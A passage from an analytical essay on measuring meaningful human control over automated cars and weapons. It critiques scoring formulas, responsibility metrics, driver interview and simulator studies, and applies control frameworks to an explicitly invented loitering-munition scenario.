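D is the root-mean-square difference between the actual and ideal weights, and L is the length of the vector of ideal weights. The last term is the smallest ratio of an actual weight to its ideal weight.

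Suppose the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each. D is then 0.189, L is 0.577, and the smallest ratio is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6:

B = (1 − 0.189/0.577) · 0.6 ≈ 0.40

Both the paper and the dissertation give 0.487 for this case, which is the result if one forgets to divide by L.

That slip is harmless, because the balance function doesn't affect the choice of manoeuvre. B depends only on the weights, so it scales every trajectory's score by the same factor. With a weight of 0.6 for the cyclist, B is again 0.40, and the four totals in the invented example fall to 0.29, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.22. The large-gap pass still scores highest. If a manufacturer gave the cyclist a weight of 0.001, all the scores would be close to zero, but the car would still pick the manoeuvre that suited the driver and the policymaker. Only a weight of exactly zero changes the outcome, because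 every score is then zero and no manoeuvre scores highest.

Suryana and colleagues suggest that engineers who want strict obedience to the law may sometimes have to change the balance function as well as the weights. But for a given set of weights, changing the function can't help, because the new factor would also be the same for every trajectory.

The balance function does matter if someone compares scores obtained with different weights or sets a pass mark, because it penalises deliberately giving one road user priority. A car that gave the cyclist a weight of 0.6, in line with the experts' concern for safety, could not score above 0.40 even if it drove perfectly.

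To protect the cyclist, the method would have to account for how well each manoeuvre serves each party. It could rank manoeuvres by their lowest party score. In the invented example, the lowest scores are 0.60, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.40, so the large-gap pass would rank first, at 0.70, without anyone setting weights. The supervision layer already uses the lowest party score, raising an alarm when it drops too far.

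### Taking away other people's options

Suryana's formulas give a metre of clearance the same value whether the cyclist is riding beside a meadow or a wall, even though a car passing beside a wall leaves the cyclist with nowhere to go. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect by counting how many safe moves one road user takes away from another.

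They need a baseline, because nobody on a road can choose to do nothing. Even standing still affects other people. They therefore give everyone a default move, and choose the defaults so that nobody collides if everyone follows them. The metric compares the number of safe moves the second road user has when the first makes the default move with the number left by the first's actual move:

Reduction = (moves left by default − moves actually left) / moves left by default

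In George and colleagues' simplest example, two cars occupy a single lane divided into cells, and the default is to stay put. If the left car stays, the right car has six safe moves. If the left car moves one cell towards it, five remain, so the reduction is 1/6, or 0.17. If the left car backs away, the right car has seven, and the result is −0.17. They call positive values assertive and negative ones courteous. A value of 1 means that one car leaves the other no safe move, and so has full causal responsibility for what happens to the other car.

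The left car has less room and only four safe moves when the right car stays put. If the right car moves one cell closer, it removes one of those four, a reduction of 0.25. When the cars drive into each other, the right car therefore gets the larger share of causal responsibility, although both moved the same distance.

The default moves influence the score here as much as the weights do in Suryana's method. If the norm is to keep moving two cells to the right, the left car's default leaves the right car only four moves. When the left car moves just one cell, the right car has five, and the left car's move scores −0.25. The same move counted as assertive when the norm was to stay put. George and colleagues treat this as a strength, since a car standing still means something different on a motorway than in a car park. But somebody has to choose the norm, and they acknowledge that defining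 default moves for every situation is difficult.

The metric doesn't depend on whether anyone crashes. In another example, a car is caught between a second car behind it and a third crossing its path. When the car behind speeds up, the metric rises from 0.3 to 0.7. It stays at 0.7 whether the middle car gets hit from behind, escapes by moving forward, or moves too far and hits the third car. If the third car then stops short of the junction, the metric falls to 0.4, even though the car behind hasn't changed its behaviour.

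The 2023 version covers a single instant on a grid and treats all moves as equally likely. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement, for analysing past events and for helping a machine decide what to do next. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends it to groups, because two cars may block the same escape route. If only one of them returned to its default move, the route would stay blocked, so the original formula gives neither car a positive value for blocking it.

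### Causing an outcome and answering for it

George and colleagues ask who is responsible when an automated car brakes hard because a child has walked into the road, and the car behind runs into it. The braking car took away the following driver's options, so it may have a high causal value, but hardly anyone would blame it or its makers for stopping. George and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a prerequisite for moral responsibility and blame, and say that measuring moral responsibility would require more factors. Their metric ignores what people knew and believed, and what had happened before.

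Tracing is about these things. A driver who faints at the wheel may leave a pedestrian with no options, yet be unable to understand or prevent it. People can also be answerable without being on the road. Uber's engineers left emergency braking to the operator in Tempe, but the metric leaves them out because they were not there. An investigator could use the metric to establish which vehicle constrained which, and would then have to find out who was answerable for the constraining vehicle's behaviour.

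### Who sets the weights?

Suryana and colleagues describe equal weights as a limitation, since real situations often need more emphasis on safety or law, and they want future research to find principled ways of setting the weights. The weights could come from the manufacturer, a regulator or a public survey, but each has drawbacks. A manufacturer would be setting the standard used to judge its own vehicles. In most countries, a survey would reach far more drivers than regular cyclists. A regulator has the best claim to decide, but in this method its own rules are one of the reasons being weighted.

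Breaking the law is also hard to express as a weight. Suryana notes that police may see compliance as all or nothing, whereas his formula lets the compliance score decline gradually. If the policymaker's score were 0 for any manoeuvre that crosses the line, staying behind would score highest in the invented example under equal weights, with 0.62 against 0.55 for the large-gap pass. The shape of a single curve can therefore determine whether a car breaks the law, and that shape is much less visible than a weight.

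The researchers hope that authorities could use the method when approving new vehicles, without access to the manufacturer's source code. They also propose working backwards from a car's choices to the weights that could have produced them. A single choice is consistent with a wide range of weights. If the car in the invented example takes the small gap, the cyclist's weight could be anything from nearly zero to 0.43, assuming the other two parties share the rest equally. An authority would need to observe many different situations to narrow the range.

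### Responding to reasons or to a formula

Tracking requires a car to respond to people's reasons, but Suryana's scores are calculated from distances and times, which stand in for those reasons. If the passenger's meeting is cancelled, there is less reason to break the law, but the driver's score still starts to fall after ten seconds. If the cyclist waves the car past, the cyclist's comfort score doesn't change. A high score therefore shows that a manoeuvre agrees with a formula about typical people, and it is evidence of tracking only to the extent that the people on the road are typical.

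*CARE-Drive* tests responsiveness in AI models that interpret images and text. It adds human reasons to the model's instructions and examines how they influence the model's decision to overtake the cyclist or stay behind. This test is more direct and closer to the original idea because it varies the reasons themselves. But a model that responds to a written list of reasons might still fail to detect the same reasons on the road.

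A car can also satisfy Suryana's formulas without serving the people they represent. The driver's score falls only while the car is within 12 metres of the cyclist. With the limits from the supervision layer, a car that stayed 13 metres behind would score a perfect 1 for the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker, matching or beating all four published manoeuvres. But it would follow the cyclist at 5 km/h for as long as they shared the road. A driver late for a meeting would probably feel that this car was not tracking their reasons, and Suryana calls for studies of whether people feel that a car is doing so.

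## Do the scores match what drivers experience and do?

Suryana's manoeuvre scores rest on formulas about typical road users, so he studied actual drivers in later chapters of his dissertation. He used interviews with Tesla drivers and a simulator experiment that compares drivers' ratings with behavioural telemetry (records of how they steered and how the car moved).

The earlier Delft project had less evidence, from two surveys with 103 and 120 participants and the simulator trials that two researchers ran on themselves. Surveys record what people say about automated driving rather than how they drive. A trial with one participant can show that a design works, but not whether a score fits drivers in general.

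### Ninety-nine Tesla drivers

For *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues reused interviews from an earlier study, in which researchers spoke over Zoom to 103 members of Tesla's test programme for "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) Beta. Of these interviews, 99 passed the quality checks. FSD Beta drives in city traffic as well as on motorways and, like the older Autopilot, is a level 2 system.

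A program searched the transcripts for places where a word about driving, such as "brake", came within about 20 words of a word about safety or trust, such as "relax". The researchers then read each passage and made two judgements: whether the driver felt safe or trusted the car, and whether the car had done what the driver expected. If it had, they counted the statement as a sign of tracking. They reported the results separately for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Added together, these come to 125 statements:

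| What the driver expressed | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what they expected. But drivers also felt safe in 13 of the 50 statements about safety in which the car had failed. One of these drivers kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another was ready to brake if the car approached a stop sign too fast. Reports of feeling unsafe are therefore better evidence about tracking than reports of feeling safe.

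Some of this agreement comes from the method. The researchers judged both the driver's feelings and the car's tracking from the same passage, so a complaint that the car braked dangerously late was evidence both of how the driver felt and of failed tracking. They had no recordings from the cars to compare with the drivers' accounts, and they recommend that future studies add telemetry.

Their coding also depends heavily on whose reasons count. One driver distrusted the system because it might brake hard for a pedestrian at a crossing. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track because the driver didn't expect it, but the pedestrian might well have wanted the car to stop. Another driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. They counted this as a failure too, although it served the driver's more distal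 plan of arriving sooner. They considered only the driver's tactical and operational reasons, and they acknowledge that other people's reasons also matter.

### Responsibility on quiet roads

In a second analysis of interviews with drivers from this programme, Suryana assessed tracing as well. He looked for three things in what drivers said:

- whether they knew that they had to keep both hands on the wheel and stay alert
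- whether they were able to take corrective action
- whether they were aware of their moral responsibility for what the car did

The interviewers asked where drivers usually put their hands, eyes and feet, how often they texted or watched videos, and whether they always stayed ready to step in. To assess tracking, Suryana judged how consistently the cars' safety features worked, along with drivers' feelings of safety and trust. Blind-spot and lane-departure features performed better than collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which gave false alarms, missed hazards and had sensors that worked poorly in bad conditions.

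Tracing varied with the road. Drivers were more vigilant with FSD Beta in cities, where they expected trouble, than with Autopilot on motorways. The more they trusted the car, the less prepared they were to correct it. Drivers generally acknowledged that they were morally responsible for supervising it, yet several described fixing a weight to the steering wheel so that the car would detect hands on the wheel when there were none.

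A driver who does this may fully understand that others could blame him for a crash. An assessor using the evaluation cascade could therefore give him a high score for understanding his moral responsibility, even though he has disabled the check meant to keep him attentive. Suryana concludes that moral responsibility alone doesn't make people follow safety rules, and that relying on constant human vigilance is fragile.

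His findings also create a problem for scoring tracing. If drivers supervise a car carefully because they don't trust it, an unreliable car could score higher than a reliable one. Manufacturers could then raise their scores by making cars more frightening, which a regulator would not want. Suryana seems to accept that distrust makes drivers more careful. One of the propositions he defended along with his dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous.

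Suryana concludes that these Teslas are partly under meaningful human control, with serious weaknesses in both tracking and tracing. Another of his propositions is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". The interviews can support a mixed verdict but not a precise degree of control, because the questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control. Drivers speaking to a researcher on camera also have a reason to sound careful, so misuse may be more common than they admitted.

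### A motorcyclist in the car's path

The simulator study by George and colleagues, also a chapter of Suryana's dissertation, dealt with both problems. The researchers wrote questions specifically for meaningful human control and recorded what each driver did.

The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and all came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel with a motor that could turn it. They drove a winding rural road with one lane in each direction. The car kept to 50 km/h and had no working pedals, so participants could only steer. The other traffic moved at 40 km/h, with nine vehicles ahead to overtake and five oncoming ones to avoid. One trip covered 1.4 km and took about 103 seconds.

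After four practice runs, each participant drove once by hand and then eight times with automation that steered along a path recorded in advance. The two versions of the automation differed in how they divided the steering:

- In **haptic shared control**, the driver and the motor both act on the wheel all the time. The driver feels the car's plan as a pull and can push against it.
- In **traded control**, one of them steers at a time. If the driver applies a torque (turning force) of more than 0.2 newton metres, roughly the effect of a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim, the automation lets go. It gradually takes over again once the driver's torque has stayed below that level for a second.

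On every automated trip, the recorded path led into the side of a motorcyclist, as if the car had failed to detect them, and no alarm sounded. The researchers had warned participants that the system was still in development and that they would have to intervene when it behaved unsafely. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position between trips so that participants couldn't learn it.

This reproduces the central problem of level 2 driving, but under favourable conditions. Participants knew that failures were possible and had to handle one on every automated trip, about once every two minutes. A Tesla driver on a motorway may go weeks without a failure, and attention drifts during those long gaps.

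### Ratings and signals

After each automated trip, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. George and colleagues based five of them on three of the four properties that earlier Delft work had derived from tracking and tracing. They left out the first property, clear limits on the situations and moral questions that a system deals with, because it was the same for both versions. The other three are that people and the automation have compatible pictures of each other and of the task, that people have the ability and authority to control the outcome, and that at least one person is aware of being responsible for what the automation does. The remaining two statements concerned feeling safe and trusting the car.

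From the telemetry, they calculated eight metrics for which they had made predictions. They expected shared control to keep drivers more engaged and make steering smoother:

| Metric | Calculation | Expected with shared control | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Time from the start of the automation's dangerous manoeuvre to the driver's response | Shorter | Shorter |
| Conflict | Average opposition between the two torques | Less | No clear difference |
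| Maximum torque | The driver's strongest effort on the wheel | Lower | Lower |
| Steering reversals | Changes of direction larger than 1°, per second | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Jerk | Root-mean-square rate at which acceleration changes | Less | No clear difference |
| Time to collision | Shortest time left before hitting the motorcyclist on the current course | Longer | Longer |
| Takeovers | Number of times the driver overrode or opposed the automation | More | More |
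| Path deviation | Root-mean-square distance from the automation's path | Larger | No clear difference |

A ninth metric, the time spent in the oncoming lane, had no prediction attached.

Conflict is the most distinctive of these metrics. At each moment it is

Conflict = −(driver's torque × automation's torque)

Torques to the left and right have opposite signs. If the driver applies 2 newton metres to the left and the automation applies 1.5 to the right, conflict is −(2 × −1.5) = 3. If both steer left with the same torques, it is −3. Positive values therefore mean that the driver and the automation are steering in opposite directions. The researchers ignored torques below 0.2 newton metres to reduce noise.

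Four of the eight predictions about the two versions held, but the way the study defined the start of a driver's reaction may have favored two of them. Under shared control, the reaction started when the two torques first opposed each other, whereas under traded control it started only once the automation's authority had dropped below a set level. Timing from these different events could explain part of the large difference in reaction times (1.33 standard deviations).

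The takeover counts have the same weakness. In shared control, every new conflict between the driver and the automation counted as a takeover, even though neither handed over control. In traded control, the automation had to regain control before the driver could take over again. Three short pushes on the wheel within two seconds could therefore count as three takeovers in shared control and one in traded control.

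Maximum torque and time to collision are safer comparisons, because their definitions don't depend on the version. The difference in maximum torque is clear, but the evidence for a difference in time to collision is weaker, with a p-value of 0.03. If the versions were equal, about 3% of such experiments would show a difference at least this large. This difference does not meet the stricter thresholds used in the dissertation, which analyses the same experiment.

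Participants also gave shared control higher ratings for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues had made no predictions about these ratings and leave the finding for later studies to confirm.

### One prediction in fifteen

The main test was whether the signals could predict how drivers felt. George and colleagues made 15 predictions, each linking one metric to one rating:

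| Statement | Metrics expected to go with lower ratings | Metrics expected to go with higher ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum torque, reversals, jerk | Time to collision | Longer reaction times went with higher ratings; no evidence for the rest |
| The car understood my intentions | Conflict, takeovers | – | More conflict went with lower ratings; no evidence for takeovers |
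| I understood the car's behaviour | Conflict, reversals | – | No evidence |
| We worked towards the same goal | Conflict, maximum torque, reversals, takeovers | – | No evidence |
| I felt responsible | – | Takeovers, path deviation | No evidence |

The results confirmed one prediction, that drivers would feel less understood when they and the automation pulled the wheel in opposite directions. Reaction time and control also had a statistically significant link, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

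With 15 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54% if no links exist and the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003. The conflict result (p = 0.001) is below this stricter threshold, but the reaction-time result (p = 0.014) is not. The conflict finding is therefore fairly solid for these participants, while the reaction-time finding could be a coincidence.

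The 13 unsupported predictions could still be true, because a sample of 24 people can easily miss a moderate effect, as George and colleagues point out. They also put all nine metrics into one statistical model, which estimates each one's contribution with the others held constant. In shared control, takeovers are by definition the moments when conflict begins, so takeovers may explain little more once the model has accounted for conflict.

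The researchers also looked for links they had not predicted by comparing all nine metrics with all seven ratings, for both versions together and for each separately. Of these 189 comparisons, 16 were significant at the 0.05 level, where chance alone would produce about nine. For shared control on its own, three of 63 were significant, which is what chance would produce. George and colleagues rightly treat these links as suggestions for future experiments.

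### Feeling in control and being in control

If drivers who react late really do feel more in control, that is a serious problem for measuring control by asking drivers. A driver who reacts late would rate her control higher even though she has less time to avoid the motorcyclist, and therefore less control in practice.

George and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that drivers who feel in control may become complacent and react late. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both the stronger feeling of control and the faster reactions. But their model already accounts for the difference between the two versions, so complacency could still explain why some drivers reacted later than others with the same version. The second explanation is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, and turning the wheel hard feels more like controlling the car than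 an early nudge does.

The rating for being understood has a different problem. The automation followed a fixed, recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so it could not understand the driver's intentions. A high rating meant only that the path and the behaviour of the wheel suited the driver. George and colleagues make this point, and add that designers may be able to make drivers feel a mutual understanding by tuning the steering, without making the car more responsive.

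Tracking requires that the automation's behaviour would change if people's reasons changed. The automation in the simulator fails this test wherever its path is fixed, even if drivers feel that it understands them. A manufacturer that optimised its cars for drivers' ratings of feeling understood could raise the score without improving tracking.

One exploratory result also suggests that feeling understood and feeling in control don't rise and fall together. In shared control, more conflict went with a stronger sense of control, perhaps because drivers who overcome the wheel's resistance notice that they are in charge. If so, reducing conflict would make drivers feel better understood but less in control. A single score that combined the two ratings could stay the same while both changed.

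George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control. The dissertation lists their paper under a working title beginning *The Illusion of Control?* Feelings still matter, since a driver who feels helpless may not intervene even when she could. But to use feelings as evidence of control, researchers would have to compare them with an independent measure of what drivers were able to do. The most obvious measure in this experiment is whether the driver avoided the motorcyclist, but it is not among the nine metrics. Researchers could also weaken the driver's influence on the steering by known amounts, without telling the driver, and see whether the ratings fell accordingly.

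### What telemetry can show

From this experiment, Suryana concludes that telemetry can capture aspects of tracking in concrete events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone.

The first part of this conclusion is plausible, because opposing torques show fairly directly when a car is working against what its driver is trying to do. The participants' written answers at the end of the experiment fit this. They felt misunderstood when the wheel resisted them or the car returned to its lane too early, and understood when the car anticipated an overtaking manoeuvre or let go at once. Subtle forces on the wheel helped them see what the car was about to do, while strong ones felt intrusive.

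The statistical evidence about single events is weaker than Suryana's wording suggests. Conflict, the confirmed metric, was averaged over the whole trip. Reaction time and time to collision, which the researchers measured at the moment of failure, did not relate to the ratings as predicted. The case for studying single events therefore rests mainly on the written answers and on an exploratory link between time to collision and feeling understood in traded control. A better test would be to ask drivers about a specific moment right after it happened, or to record their impressions continuously. George and colleagues suggest physiological signals such as heart rate for this purpose.

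Sorting the written answers also involved judgement. Two coders independently decided whether each of 57 factors was present in the participants' responses, and agreed on 38, or 67%. For the same study, the dissertation reports agreement on 42 out of 53, or 79%. In both versions the coders settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper on the evaluation cascade doesn't report an agreement rate.

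Even a reliable measure of conflict between driver and car would detect only one kind of tracking failure. Low conflict can mean that the car does what its driver wants, or that the driver isn't paying attention. In the fatal Florida crash of 2016, the driver was hardly in conflict with his Tesla, because he wasn't touching the controls. Telemetry also leaves out the reasons of people who aren't touching the wheel, including the motorcyclist.

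For tracing, participants felt fairly responsible with both versions, and neither takeovers nor path deviation predicted how responsible they felt. This is only weak evidence that behaviour and responsibility are unrelated, because the researchers had told everyone beforehand to intervene when necessary, so the ratings may have varied too little to reveal a link. The researchers also asked only one question about responsibility, which covered participants' awareness of it but not whether an investigator could trace an outcome back to someone.

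The better argument is conceptual. Two drivers could swerve around the motorcyclist in exactly the same way and produce identical telemetry. One knows that the automation misses motorcycles and accepts that avoiding them is her job, while the other reacts by reflex and believes that any crash would be the manufacturer's fault. Only the first driver satisfies tracing. If neither driver did, a designer still might, but steering data wouldn't show what the designer knows.

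The written answers show why responsibility ratings need interpretation. One participant felt less responsible when the wheel forced a movement on them, and another when traded control let them leave the wheel alone. Some felt more responsible because they didn't trust the system, and several felt less responsible on straight or empty roads, much as the Tesla drivers had. George and colleagues note that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limits may have made that responsibility hard to fulfil. A high rating may therefore show that a driver has accepted blame for something she couldn't prevent.

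### Samples and replication

Neither study had a representative sample. The Tesla drivers, from the United States and Canada, had joined a test programme for unfinished software and then volunteered through social media to talk about it. People who had tried such a system and given up on it were probably less likely to take part, which would make trust look more common than it is.

The researchers recruited participants for the simulator study through flyers, personal contacts and referrals from other participants. Nobody was older than 36, and many had little experience of automated cars. Some may have known the researchers or their theory, which could have influenced their answers about control and responsibility. George and colleagues therefore present their results as preliminary evidence for a method rather than as findings about drivers in general. They also warn that people may take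 more risks and feel safer in a simulator than on a road, a difference that would matter even more when measuring soldiers under pressure.

The interview paper and the simulator paper both come entirely from Delft, and the simulator paper cites no repetition of its measures by another group. The dissertation chapter and the paper analyse the same set of drivers, so they do not independently confirm the result. George and colleagues took the idea of combining ratings with recorded behaviour from Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, who had studied people working with robots in a firefighting game. That study covered only tracing, and its players chose between separate actions instead of steering continuously, so it does not test the driving metrics.

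Other researchers had already used some of the signals, such as steering reversals to measure effort and opposing torques to measure disagreement. Their work supports these narrower uses but does not establish that the signals measure meaningful human control. In the Delft experiment, reversals predicted none of the ratings.

George and colleagues nevertheless propose practical uses for such experiments. Manufacturers could submit the results when they seek approval for a car, regulators could demand design changes if a system did badly, and licensing bodies could test how well people work with automation. The first two uses require evidence that a better result means more actual control, which the experiment does not provide. The third is closer to what the metrics can already do, because an examiner can time a driver's response to a staged failure without asking how she felt. George and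 colleagues have published their data and analysis scripts, so another group can check the calculations, but testing whether conflict predicts anything in other drivers will take a new experiment.

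## What would the metrics measure in a weapon?

People first demanded meaningful human control over weapons. Calvert thinks one framework can serve both weapons and cars, and he describes his 2025 framework as "domain-agnostic", meaning that its principles hold for any autonomous system. A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, is a hard test of that claim.

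In a hypothetical mission, a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy a vehicle-mounted air-defence radar somewhere in four square kilometres of farmland. The munition can circle for up to 40 minutes. It searches for the radar with its own sensors and may strike without human approval, but an operator watches its video and can abort the attack. The mission and all its scores are invented because Calvert's survey of defence research reports no use of a Delft score on a military system.

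### A framework for any autonomous system

Calvert derived nine principles from research on weapons, driving and healthcare, and from five related ideas about how people should oversee machines. Tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal influence come from the driving project. Redundancy, a backup for when the machine or its user fails, is new to the theory.

His framework is a diagram of three groups, arranged by how closely they influence the machine. The innermost group contains the machine, its user and any remote supervisor. The next contains designers, manufacturers, user training and the machine's surroundings, and the outermost contains governments, regulators and society.

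Many of the people and organisations involved with the munition fit into this diagram. The operator is a supervisor, the company that built the munition is the manufacturer, and the defence ministry is part of the government. But the diagram has no place for the commander who launched the attack or the legal adviser who reviewed it. An assessor could count the commander as a user, but Calvert's user shares operational control with the machine, and this commander may never touch the controls.

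The outermost group also contains a single society, whose norms the machine should respect. A car's owner and the people it might hit usually belong to the same society. The farmers under the munition may belong to a different society from the government that bought it. They also have no say in its design, although Calvert wants a broad range of stakeholders to help design and evaluate a system.

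Calvert expects users to adapt the framework by identifying the constraints of their own field, deciding where people must be able to intervene, and checking the result with stakeholders. In his worked example, a medical AI suggests diagnoses and a physician approves each one before treatment begins. He leaves it to users to define whose reasons the system should track, and he writes that attempts to quantify control appear to be "very domain specific". His claim that the framework is general therefore covers a list of things to examine, but not the scores and equations that the Delft group developed for cars.

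### Kwik's commander

Kwik (2022) offers the most detailed alternative for weapons in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. He collected statements about human control that states, campaign groups, international organisations and scholars made between 2013 and 2021, and combined their common elements into a sequence of steps. Calvert objects that Kwik concentrates on the operator and leaves out other people who influence a weapon from further away.

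The first half of this objection is mistaken. Kwik's central figure is the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon, usually a commander. Kwik leaves the Deployer out of his diagram because the whole diagram represents that person's thinking. The diagram does show an operator, which may have misled Calvert. Kwik's framework includes an operator only if someone stays connected to the weapon after launch, and he notes that his sources disagree about whether control requires this connection.

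The second half is fair. Kwik covers only the operational phase, so he leaves out the people who design, buy and test weapons. He does acknowledge that commanders depend on them. For example, if a munition's designers provided no way to set a time limit, the commander can only accept it without one or choose another weapon.

Kwik's commander proceeds as follows:

1. Learn how the weapon works, what the area is like, and how the weapon will react to it.
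2. Decide whether to use the weapon at all.
3. If so, set limits on its targets, area and time, and possibly keep someone connected to it.
4. Predict the result from this knowledge and these limits.

Kwik considers the second step a commander's most powerful form of control. The third can include changes to the surroundings, such as closing a road to keep civilians away. This is the same idea as giving cyclists their own lane when a car cannot deal with them safely.

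He also uses these steps to answer the worry that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. A programmer may understand the weapon but be too far from the attack, while the commander is close to it but may claim that the malfunction was unforeseeable. Kwik replies that a commander who has followed the steps has both the relevant knowledge and a causal role. This is close to the tracing condition, which also requires the same person to have both the understanding and the responsibility.

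Kwik's solution works only if commanders can acquire the knowledge. He concedes that modern AI remains difficult to understand, and that designers have to make a system transparent before a commander sees it. The framework reflects what people have said control requires, and he gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it. He did not test whether commanders who follow the steps make better predictions.

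### An F-16 in the rain

Merel Ekelhof doubts that operators control even ordinary weapons in the way the debate assumes. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. She draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and observation of military exercises.

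The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates and an estimate of the damage to expect around it, then flies to the area. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the target and makes no legal assessment. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander examined and approved the target before take-off.

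An assessor who scored only the pilot would rate this routine mission poorly. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control at different stages, and that it is better to ask how the whole military organisation secures control over its important decisions. For the munition, an assessor would therefore have to interview both the operator watching the video and the people who chose the radar as a target.

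Ekelhof shows where to look for control, but not how much there is. The pilot trusts the commander, who relies on the intelligence staff, and each of them may assume that somebody else has checked for civilians. The more people share the work, the easier it is for understanding and responsibility to end up with different people. Calvert cites her work to support looking at the whole chain, but her work also strengthens the case for scoring each person individually.

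Calvert also reviews the comprehensive human oversight framework by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum. It divides control into three layers: the technology, the people who interact with it and the institutions that govern it. An assessor fills in nine boxes, covering each layer before, during and after the use of a weapon.

For the munition, the boxes for before launch contain the government's mandate, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how soldiers may use force) and the commander's limits. After the attack, soldiers assess the damage and write a report, which in the Netherlands goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. The boxes for the attack itself contain much less, because the munition picks its own target, the operator can do little except stop it, and no outside institution is watching. A car has a similar gap while it drives, but investigators can usually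 visit the scene of a crash.

### Five people and their reasons

The proximity scale needs new entries for the munition. Some come from the law of armed conflict. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), that law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

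| Person, from closest to furthest | Example of a reason |
|---|---|
| Operator | Abort now, because someone has walked into view |
| Commander | Destroy the radar before friendly aircraft arrive |
| Legal adviser | Spare civilians, and keep any harm to them proportionate |
| Developer | Use the sensor only in conditions in which engineers have tested it |
| Government | Keep to the rules of engagement |

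This list already improves on checking only whether the weapon hit what its operator wanted to hit. But the order of the people differs from the order of the reasons. The legal adviser may sit next to the commander, while the duty to spare civilians comes from treaties that are older and more general than the government's rules for this operation. That duty also binds everyone in the table. An assessor would do better to list people and reasons separately, then record who is supposed to act on which reason.

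Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a policy under which the more distal reason wins every conflict, which could be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a family moves into a farmhouse near the radar. The commander has allowed for some civilian harm, and the legal adviser considers the attack lawful even with the family there, but the operator wants to abort. The commander's plan is more distal than the operator's intention, so under this policy the munition would still strike.

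The same policy that stops a reckless driver from overriding society's norms would, in this attack, remove a person's last chance to show restraint. A safer policy would let the munition strike only if nobody with the authority to stop it has done so. It would require a list of the people with that authority, but their order wouldn't matter. Kwik found that many of his sources treat the ability to abort as an important part of human control.

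### Would it hold fire?

To test tracking, an assessor has to change the situation and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes with it. The most important test for the munition is whether it would hold fire if civilians entered the area. The assessor also needs other tests, because a munition that never attacked anything would always pass this one.

| Change to the situation | What the munition should do |
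|---|---|
| None: the radar stands alone in a field | Strike |
| Civilians walk up to the radar | Hold fire |
| A farm lorry of similar shape replaces the radar | Hold fire |
| The commander calls off the attack | Hold fire |
| The weather changes, and nothing else does | Strike |

The second and third changes concern facts, and the fourth concerns a person's reasons. The last change should make no difference. Kwik mentions a neural network that reportedly learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by whether the sky was sunny or overcast. Tests in only one kind of weather would have missed this.

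The correct response in the second row depends on a decision that somebody has to make before the test. The law forbids disproportionate harm to civilians, so an attack can be lawful even if the commander expects it to harm some. Here the commander has decided to accept no civilian harm, so the only correct response is to hold fire. A munition that never strikes within 50 metres of a person without a uniform might then pass without weighing civilian harm itself, because it would be tracking the decision of a commander who had already weighed it.

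If the commander instead wanted the munition itself to judge proportionality, the assessor would have to vary the value of the target as well as the number of civilians. Two experienced lawyers might disagree about many of these cases, and the assessor couldn't fairly mark the munition wrong for giving the same answer as one of them. Like the scores for routes and manoeuvres, the test is most reliable where everyone agrees on the answer.

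The Delft researchers regard tracking as a property of the whole system, so the operator should take part in the test. If the software held fire in 80 out of 100 trials with civilians, and the operator aborted 15 of the other 20 attacks, the whole system would have held fire in 95. An assessor should report the 80 and the 15 as well as the 95, because the 95 depends on the operator having a working connection and enough time, and neither is certain in combat.

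A small number of trials also leaves the failure rate uncertain. If the system held fire in all of 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which soldiers will use the munition.

The test keeps the best part of the theory of tracking. It produces a rate with a clear meaning and doesn't require anyone to choose weights for the commander's and the civilians' reasons. Its main limitation is that each rate applies only to the changes the assessor thought of.

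### The cascade on a chain of command

The evaluation cascade rates four aspects from 0 to 5 and takes the lowest result. The munition flies itself, so it gets 5 for operational control, as the dual-mode car did. Human involvement gets 4, because the operator can abort the attack but doesn't have to approve it. For the other two aspects, an assessor rates each person in the chain. These scores are also invented:

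| | C. Understanding and use | D. Moral responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Commander | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Legal adviser | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Developer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
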